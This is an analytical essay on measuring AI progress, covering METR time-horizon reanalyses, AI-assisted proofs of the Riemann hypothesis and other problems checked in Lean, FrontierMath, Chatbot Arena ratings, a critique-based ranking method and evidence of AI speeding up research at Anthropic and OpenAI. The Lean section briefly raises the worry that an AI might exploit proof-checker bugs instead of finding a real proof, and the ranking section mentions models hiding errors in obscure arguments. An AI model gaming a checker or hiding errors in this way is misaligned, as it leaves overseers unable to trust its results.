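The straight line already fails for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. The two statisticians instead fitted one flexible curve, shared by all the models, that converts human time into difficulty and never goes down. They also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and let related tasks be hard or easy together.

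The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for models than a two-minute one. Elsewhere, it was close to METR's straight line. A rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

To check that they had not just fitted noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curves to four, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Their curves predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates for these models were outside METR's confidence intervals.

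The best models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4, in early 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour two years later. Growth in horizons seemed to speed up in the same period, but another of Nguyen and Fithian's results makes it unlikely that the flat stretch was the cause. They estimated each model's ability directly, as a position on the difficulty scale, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. Because METR's formula ignores the flat stretch, its figures behave like ability scores expressed in hours and don't jump there as true horizons would.

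This makes METR's trend more credible, but not its units. If METR reports that a model has a 10-minute horizon, the model's place relative to other models is probably about right, but the figure of 10 minutes may not be accurate.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the line relating difficulty to human time should stay straight for longer tasks. If it is flat somewhere between a day and a month, horizons could lengthen very quickly through that range while ability rises at the usual pace, and if it is steep there, horizons could seem to stall. They recommend plotting difficulty against human time for each new set of tasks, which would show either problem.

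Outside software, how long a task takes people is sometimes a poor guide to how hard it is for models, whether the task is short or long. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak connection between the two when it tried the method on questions about videos. Another group studied a wide range of paid work and also found that models' success depended little on how long the work took people. Researchers can still calculate a time horizon for such tasks, but a longer one would not mean much.

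### Growth curves that fit equally well

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a straight line on it means that time horizons double at a constant rate. In 2025 METR found that constant doubling fitted the data much better than growth by a fixed number of minutes a year, or than a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. It has also rejected an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. But the beginning of an S-shaped curve looks just like constant doubling, and METR says that small differences in the data would give very different estimates of where the curve would level off. The chart is therefore evidence that a slowdown has not begun, but it provides almost no evidence about whether one is near.

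The data are not much better at showing whether growth is still speeding up, as Epoch AI found with its own curves. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted several curves to METR's individual task results and reached a similar conclusion in February. The curves agree about the past but not about when the 50% horizon will reach a month, or 125 years, a milestone that some forecasters use:

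| Growth in the logarithm of the horizon | One month | 95% range for one month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |

The dates given by the straight line and the quadratic differ by 10 months for the first milestone, a one-month horizon, and by more than two and a half years for the second. All three ranges for the first milestone overlap, so even knowing when it was reached might not have been enough to tell which curve was right.

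The results since February favour the faster curves. GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from there, it would reach a month in spring 2027, counting a month as about 167 working hours, or at the end of 2027, counting all 730 hours. Both dates are earlier than the straight line implies. But the 40-hour figure comes from METR's new tasks, and changing the tasks has shifted the trend before.

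Moss also criticises the 80% horizons, which matter more to anyone who wants to rely on a model. An 80% horizon could be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, or on a task picked at random. Moss says that METR calculates roughly the former. The two differ because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Suppose that a third of two-hour tasks are of average difficulty, a third are easier by three units of log-odds, and a third are harder by the same amount. A model with an 80% chance on the average tasks would have about a 99% chance on the easier ones and 17% on the harder ones, so its chance on a random two-hour task would be only 65%.

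For a model to succeed on 80% of random tasks, the tasks would have to be shorter, and Moss estimates that the horizon would be about ten times shorter. The, usual headline figure, the 50% horizon, doesn't have this problem because the extra successes on easy tasks balance the extra failures on hard ones.

### Whether exponential hours mean exponential ability

METR's results are often quoted as evidence that AI ability is growing exponentially. Lewis accepts that horizons have grown exponentially but thinks that this may be a fact about people. As a task gets harder, the time that a person needs for it doesn't rise steadily but explodes. He suggests that the time is roughly proportional to

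10^(difficulty − ability)

where the ability is that of the person doing the task. Someone who needs an hour for one task would need 10 hours for a task one unit harder, and 100 hours for a task two units harder. Now suppose that a model gets better by one unit every year. In three successive years, it masters the one-hour task, the 10-hour task and the 100-hour task. Its horizon grows tenfold a year, and its ability by the same amount each year.

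A good deal of evidence suggests that human time works this way. Lewis can recall the multiplication table much faster than a child can work it out, but he might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer at once. Few people would say that the three differ in mathematical ability by factors of thousands. Psychologists find that response times usually spread out evenly on a logarithmic scale, from tests of reaction speed to long tests without a time limit, and that a more able person is faster by a constant factor. When several of METR's contractors did the same task, their times varied in much the same way.

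The plain scores on METR's tasks also look less dramatic than the horizons. Lewis plotted the share of tasks each model completed, and it rose in a nearly straight line until about 2024, then in a steeper straight line. Each gain of 6 percentage points matches about one doubling of the horizon, so a model that goes from 50% to 62% has a horizon about four times as long.

Lewis's most striking example is the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Their horizons were 293 and 719 minutes after METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026. If ability is proportional to the horizon, this minor update in early 2026 was a bigger advance (426 minutes) than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes). By the same arithmetic, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

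The comparison is a little unfair because the figure for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain. On the 80% horizon, the step was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But any quantity that more than doubles in one step grows more in that step than in all its earlier progress, and Lewis finds this again between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, where the estimates are better. The step to Opus 4.6 looks far more reasonable when measured in doublings. The horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 added 1.3 more doublings, about a tenth of the earlier progress.

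Nguyen and Fithian's finding that log horizons are almost the same as ability scores fits Lewis's interpretation well but doesn't prove it, since their ability scores have equal units only if one accepts log-odds as the unit. Progress hasn't slowed on either interpretation. It has been accelerating the whole time when measured in hours, while in doublings it was steady until about 2023 and has been faster since.

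Lewis has doubts about the faster part too. METR's set combines short tasks, such as single steps in programming, with long ones that need many steps. The short tasks make up roughly the easiest quarter. The line of scores bends at about 25%, where models had passed most short tasks and begun on the long ones.

A small improvement has more effect on a long task because the success rates of the steps multiply. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 95% to 97%, its chance of getting 20 steps in a row right rises from 36% to 54%. The gain on the 20 steps is larger even in log-odds (0.8 against 0.5). So a model that improved steadily would appear to improve faster when it moved from the short tasks to the long ones. In support, Lewis notes that the trend in METR's 2025 paper was steeper when METR used only the main group of longer tasks.

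This could explain some of the bend in 2024, though reasoning models arrived at the same time and would also have caused one. It can't hide a later slowdown, because all leading models since then have been well past the join. Their horizons have kept doubling every three or four months.

### The case for taking hours at face value

Hours may be the right unit, without rescaling, for people who care more about how much work a model can do than how clever it is. Employers pay for labour by the hour. At $50 an hour, a 10-hour task is worth about $500 and a 40-hour task about $2,000, so a model that can do tasks twice as long saves twice as much pay each time it succeeds. Lewis sets out this argument and doubts it, but he agrees that "twice as productive" is not a crazy reading of a doubled horizon. Our sense that ability grows more slowly than time horizons do may also be misleading. Our eyes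 and ears respond roughly to the logarithm of brightness and loudness, and our intuitions about ability could work the same way.

The argument is strongest for work that people can't split up. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could do them at once. A model with a one-hour horizon can already do all of that work, so a longer horizon adds nothing. Finding a fault in a complicated system can't be split up this way, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. How useful a longer horizon is therefore depends on how much work can't be split up, which METR's chart doesn't measure.

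Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the chart implies.

Lewis adds that horizons have been a poor guide to productivity even in programming. During 2025 and early 2026, the longest horizon rose from about one hour to about five. METR's studies of software engineers over roughly that period found effects on their speed ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain. Some engineers told Lewis that they had stopped writing code by hand, a large change in how they worked that did not show up in the horizon trend. Models may have become good enough for this some time before engineers had the tools and habits to use them that way.

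Hours also can't measure tasks that the people being timed would never finish. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity, but most physicists then could not have done it in any amount of time.

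## Problems without a known answer, and work that examiners cannot judge

METR could not have timed people proving the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had proved it. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and a mathematician working with an AI model proved it in November 2026. A test made of open problems has no official answers that could be wrong, and its difficulty isn't limited to what the best people can solve. But the model's answers still have to be checked, which a computer can do in mathematics.

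### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Lean is a language for writing mathematics in enough detail that a program can check it. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. People have to check only that the formal statement of the theorem matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, and that statement is usually short even when the proof is long.

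Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the Riemann proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. He had tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

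- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

AI models found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers during 2026, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one try this unless asked to. He wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

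Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had already argued in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that formal proofs don't solve the problem of judging AI. If an AI's formal proof is too long to read, they wrote, people have to trust the AI they are trying to evaluate. The Riemann proof is far too long to read, but nobody had to trust Claude, because the checkers don't depend on Claude. Their other objection, that most work can't be stated formally at all, is stronger.

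### The results of autumn 2026

AI models settled several famous problems within about two months:

| Problem | Result | Released | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | Proved | 6 October | Probably little: most results released with it came from one prompt |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted | 26 October | None in finding the core of Anthropic's version |
| Riemann hypothesis | Proved | 20 November | Months of guidance from an expert |
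| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Disproved | 4 December | One of two proofs follows a programme that mathematicians had developed |

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast method can do it. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in a batch of 372 results, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

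Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. In messages that Aaronson (2026) published on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she said the proof introduces a completely new kind of code, unlike the codes people had tried, and called it "some alien craziness".

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI released a refutation with a Lean proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said a Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

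People did much more of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. By his own account, Levent Alpöge started with an easier setting, then moved the search to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that current AI could not have done the work alone.

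The smooth Poincaré conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. OpenAI's counterexample is a space that matches it only continuously. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof proves that one such space exists, and that OpenAI's papers extend the result to infinitely many. OpenAI gave two proofs, and at first only one had a Lean version. The other uses tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison had defined with two colleagues (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026).

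### No ceiling at the level of the best people

These results show that AI's progress in mathematics did not stop at the level of the best people, since leading mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades without solving them. Kosoy's imitation plateau implies that a model can't answer questions that no one it learned from could answer. If such a plateau exists, other kinds of training have taken models past it in mathematics.

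However, there are thousands of open problems, and AI might solve only those that happen to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the Riemann hypothesis answers this objection because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. The choice of problem was therefore fair, but the proof shows what Claude can do with an expert's help. OpenAI's single-prompt results are better evidence of what a model can do alone, but OpenAI chose which of them to publish.

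Companies can also put far more effort into a problem than any person could, so a success might come from persistence more than from ability. Persistence doesn't seem to explain ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens, or about $200 each, according to the company's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People had made no progress on the main result of any of these problems for at least a decade.

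### Why the proofs don't give a rate of growth

Open problems have no common unit of difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years and the Unique Games Conjecture for 24, but this does not show that the first was seven times as hard. A problem can stay open because it is hard, because few people have tried it, or because the idea needed to solve it belongs to another field.

Experts' expectations aren't a reliable unit either. In November, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any value above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Either he was right and AI is close to settling that problem too, or a leading expert misjudged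 the difficulty of a central problem in his own field.

Even progress on a single problem can be uneven. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros are less than 1/2 away from the line. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already reduced this bound to 3/8. Alpöge's proof then reduced it to zero. The first advance covered a quarter of the way and the second covered the rest, but that doesn't make the second advance three times as large.

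Calculating a success rate also requires the number of failures, which companies seldom publish. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI described its August results as a selection, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that OpenAI had made about 500 attempts for 10 solutions.

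That would be a success rate of 2%. If OpenAI tried 1,000 problems to get its 372 results in October, the rate rose to 37% in two months. If it tried 18,600, the rate was still 2%, and the larger number of proofs came only from more attempts.

Researchers who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, did report their failures. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) says they had tried it on 67 problems by late May 2025. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36, and fell short on the other 8. One of the researchers noted that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. A newer system could attempt the same 67 problems, but it may have seen the earlier solutions in training, and on 23 of them it would have to beat the record AlphaEvolve set.

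Human guidance and computing power also vary from problem to problem. Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used, as the anonymous blog Grey Enlightenment notes in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). If one problem takes a single prompt and another takes months of guidance, the difference could come from the problems, the models, or how much the people involved wanted a particular answer.

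Results can also be released some time after they are found. OpenAI's Unique Games paper is dated 23 September, almost two weeks before its release. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge wrote that the timing of his announcement was subject to a constraint he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership.

The closest thing to a fair race came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which says that a quantity called the permanent is much harder to calculate than the similar-looking determinant. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the two. Both proofs show that calculating the permanent takes a number of steps that grows faster than any power of n, the size of the problem. The logarithm of the minimum number of steps they establish grows like (log n)^(4/3) in Anthropic's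 proof and (log n)^(5/4) in OpenAI's, so Anthropic's result is stronger. This ranks the proofs, but it doesn't show whether one company's model is better, or by how much.

### FrontierMath and sets of unsolved problems

A fixed set of problems with known answers gives every model a score. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in November 2024, was the hardest such test in mathematics. Its problems can take experts hours or days to solve, and research mathematicians needed months to write a few hundred of them. A program can check the answers, which are numbers or other objects.

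At first, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. Marro and colleagues note that by December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 40.7% on the first three tiers and 31.3% on Tier 4, the hardest. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, so even the hardest part of the test stayed difficult for models for less than two years.

The rise from 31.3% to 98% is a gain of 4.7 in log-odds over nine months. But Tier 4 has only about 50 problems, so Astra failed about one. One more failure would have lowered its score to 96% and the gain to 4.0. We can therefore tell from FrontierMath that models improved enormously during 2026, but no longer by how much, and it will be even less useful for measuring the next models.

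Examiners who want harder problems have to use ones that nobody, or hardly anybody, has solved. For First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, leading experts set ten research problems that they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the answers were complete proofs in specialised areas, which were hard to check without expert review. The results therefore depended on how much time a few specialists could spare.

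Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* uses problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Even when nobody knows the answer, a program can check a proposed one if checking is easier than finding it. For example, it may be very hard to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give a certain 300-digit number, but a computer can easily check a proposed pair by multiplying them.

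A set of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check could measure growth better than a list of announcements if its designers fixed the problems in advance, gave every model the same budget and published the failures. But every model would start at zero, as on Humanity's Last Exam, and each solution would use up a problem, because later models can learn a public answer in training. The set would also leave out most of mathematics, where an answer is a proof or an explanation rather than an object that a program can test.

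### Ratings from people's votes

Most of what people ask chatbots has no answer key or proof checker, so some ratings depend on what users prefer. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Statisticians calculate ratings from the votes with essentially the same formula used in chess. These ratings have no maximum because each model competes against other models.

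Voters can judge answers only by the differences they notice. If one answer contains an obvious mistake, most people will vote for the other. If both look right, they have to choose by something else, such as length, layout or friendliness, even if one contains an error that an expert would notice.

Suppose a new model wins 80% of the votes on questions where voters can see a difference in quality. On the rest, either the votes divide evenly, or the new model wins 60% of them because its style is more pleasing. Its lead in Elo points would be:

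| Share of questions with a visible difference | Lead if style has no effect | Lead with the more pleasing style |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 108 | 147 |
| 10% | 21 | 85 |

The first row could represent two early models, and the second two recent ones that rarely make mistakes an ordinary user can see. If style has no effect, the lead falls from 108 points to 21, which would look like a slowdown even though the new model is still just as much better wherever voters can tell the difference. If the new model also has the more pleasing style, it leads by 85 points, but three-quarters of that lead comes from style. So the Elo ratings that Obegi cited as evidence of a slowdown in raw intelligence could have flattened because voters were reaching the limit of what they could judge.

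A statistician can adjust the ratings for length and layout, which are easy to count, but not for an error that nobody noticed. Harder questions would reveal more differences only if the voters could answer them. Replacing the voters with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. Marro and colleagues cite research in which AI judges favoured longer answers and were influenced by which answer came first.

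### Ranking models by the faults they find

Marro and colleagues propose a method for a time when people can no longer write hard enough questions or judge whole answers. People decide only whether a particular complaint about an answer is justified. An answer counts as correct if no other model can prove a fault in it. In their trial, eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, took part in five steps:

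1. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, together with its own answer.
2. The other models looked for faults in the question and the answer. A single justified complaint removed the question, and the model could try again up to a limit of five attempts.
3. The seven other models answered each question that survived.
4. The model that had written the question either accepted each answer or named a specific fault, such as a counterexample or a missing step.
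5. The two models debated the complaint, and the remaining models voted on it. If the vote was not unanimous, a person decided.

The second step stops a model from winning with questions that have no answer. This step was hard for the weaker models. GPT-3.5 produced a valid question in only 8 of the 44 areas, while the four strongest models did so in all of them.

There were 1,897 attempts to answer the 271 surviving questions. The question-writers challenged about 620 answers, and the AI judges unanimously upheld 566 of those complaints. Only 44 complaints went to human judges, equal to about 2% of all attempts. These judges all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science and could use AI tools to help them understand a complaint. Including the trial runs, they made 186 rulings in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour each.

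The ranking comes from a version of the Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

P is the chance that an answer survives, β is the strength of the model that answers, α is the strength of the model that wrote the question, and δ is how much harder the question is than the others that model wrote. A question counts as hard if strong models fail it, so nobody has to rate its difficulty in advance. Marro and colleagues use β as the measure of ability, because a model that writes difficult questions isn't necessarily more capable in general.

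They compared the resulting ranking with the models' scores in three mathematics competitions. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was between 0.82 and 0.85. Most of that correlation could come from separating two very unequal groups of models. Four of the eight models scored between 82% and 98% in the competitions, and the other four scored below 28%. A ranking that put the right models in each group but ordered them at random within it would have a correlation of 0.76 on average. The trial therefore shows that the method can separate GPT-3.5 from GPT-5.2, but it gives little evidence on whether the method can separate two leading models, which anyone tracking growth would need. The competitions could not settle that because they were too easy for the strongest four models.

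Scores from this method are also relative. If stronger critics later find faults in old answers, the older models' ratings will fall and the gap to newer models will widen, even though no model has changed. Marro and colleagues would rerun the old questions with the new critics, so that every answer at least gets the same scrutiny.

### Whether a flaw is easier to check than a solution

The method only works if a model or person who couldn't solve a problem can still recognise a flaw in someone else's solution. Marro and colleagues tested this by treating the judgements of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as correct. GPT-5.4 judged that the eight models' answers were correct 16% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, while their verdicts in critiques were right 88% to 96% of the time. GPT-3.5 had the lowest share of correct answers, but 95% of its verdicts were right.

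High agreement is easy to get when one verdict is much more common than the other. A judge who upheld every complaint in the main trial without reading it would have matched the AI panel's verdict at least nine times in ten. Marro and colleagues also found that rankings hardly changed when weak models replaced the human judges, but the humans had decided too few cases to affect the rankings much.

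They also looked for missed errors by checking whether surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 4.2% of the pairs it examined. The rate was between 14% and 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% when both answers came from leading models. This suggests that few wrong answers from the leading models survived. However, two models can make the same mistake, especially if they learned from similar data, and this check would not detect it.

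The questions were also within human understanding. One asked for the singular points and genus of a plane curve, a standard exercise for graduate students. The trial therefore tested weak AI judges on work that skilled people could have checked, on the assumption that the results would also apply to people judging work beyond their own ability.

The proofs of autumn 2026 are a harder test, with mixed results. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. They had found flaws in an argument that none of them could have completed, as the method requires.

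The Unique Games paper was harder to judge. Moshkovitz complained that it relied on earlier work without discussing why impossibility results didn't rule this out. This was the kind of narrow objection that the method gives to a human judge, and she knew the subject as well as almost anyone. She could not settle it by reading the paper, but the Lean proof showed that the theorem was right.

The method would also reject some correct work. To stop models from hiding errors in pages of impenetrable argument, it lets a critic win by showing that an answer is too obscure to check in the time allowed. Alpöge's 250,000-page version would have lost under that rule, although the theorem is true. A model's rating could therefore level off when its arguments become too hard for its judges to follow, even if it keeps getting better at finding correct ones.

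## Research work inside AI companies, and tasks that are hard to check

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. This work has no maximum score, and it includes decisions that no program can check, such as which experiment to run. If AI speeds up this work, AI itself could improve faster. But the records are private, so outsiders depend on what the companies publish and on the few people they let in.

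### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team from METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its access, which included data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training computation, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team conducted about 15 staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the study.

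METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear specifications. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
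| AECI, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Epoch AI's public scores are roughly consistent with the main analysis. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025 and by about 24 a year after that, or 1.8 times as fast.

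METR suggests that the figure for all developers is lower because Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The timing nostalgebraist pointed out suggests a third reason. The earlier period already includes OpenAI's speed-up but not Anthropic's, so part of Anthropic's gain could come from starting late with methods that OpenAI was already using.

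METR guesses that AI assistance causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, but it thinks causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report.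 The public can compare the measured speed-up with other data, but has to trust METR about what caused it. Even the full report might not establish the cause, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### One jump or a steeper trend

Anthropic's released models could also fit a less dramatic explanation, in which progress made one jump, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz calls this a valid reading of the public data, though he was always sceptical of it. An unusually large training run could produce such a jump, as Todd suggested in the spring.

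Suppose a company's models used to gain 12 points a year. They now either jump by 12 points in the sixth month and otherwise improve at the old pace, or improve steadily at twice the old pace:

| Months | Total gain with one jump | Total gain at twice the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 21 | 18 |
| 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 24 | 36 | 48 |

Both accounts give the same total after a year, so only the models in between can show which is right. A company releases few models in a year, but it trains others that it keeps internal. METR's chart includes some of these, and Mowshowitz argues that they rule out a single jump. Including the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

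The internal models help only if the chart dates every model the same way. Suppose Anthropic released each model three months after finishing it. A chart that dated the last model by its completion and all the others by their release would make 15 months of progress appear to take 12, so a constant pace would look 25% faster.

Public scores since the jump are also evidence for a steeper trend. Claude Fable 5, a released model of the same class as Mythos, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index in June, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Anthropic therefore gained 12 points in five months, compared with the 5 or 6 expected at the old pace. But this compares only two models, and there could have been both a jump and a steeper trend.

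### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra explains why in three steps.

Models improve because companies use more computation and because researchers find methods that get more from it. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computation still contributes one unit, better methods have to contribute three, three times as much as before, to raise the total from two units to four. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

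Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so if computation stays fixed, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work done. Doubling the pace would then take four times as much work.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which makes the next ones harder to find. Cotra therefore guesses that the researchers now need to be about ten times as productive, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a factor of about 12.

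In the same model, if AI doubled researchers' productivity, they would find better methods 1.4 times as fast, and total progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt had expected a similar speed-up for 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

Other productivity measurements are below a factor of ten but don't rule it out. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the modelling and the conclusion.

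A randomised trial does not rely on self-reports or lines of code. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight working hours to speed up a program for training models. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

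The trial compared two models with each other, not with work done without AI, so the total benefit of AI could be much larger than 1.8. It also used a single task with a fixed goal and a result that a computer can measure, the speed of a program, whereas a researcher's job includes choosing the goal.

### Tasks that researchers delegate at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The company expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agents' activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.

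OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined how well agents did on the work that its researchers gave them. An agent succeeded if it finished the task without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these success rates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
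| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are consistent with the September announcement, but "can" is a weak claim. A system that can do some tasks that take days may still fail most tasks that take an afternoon.

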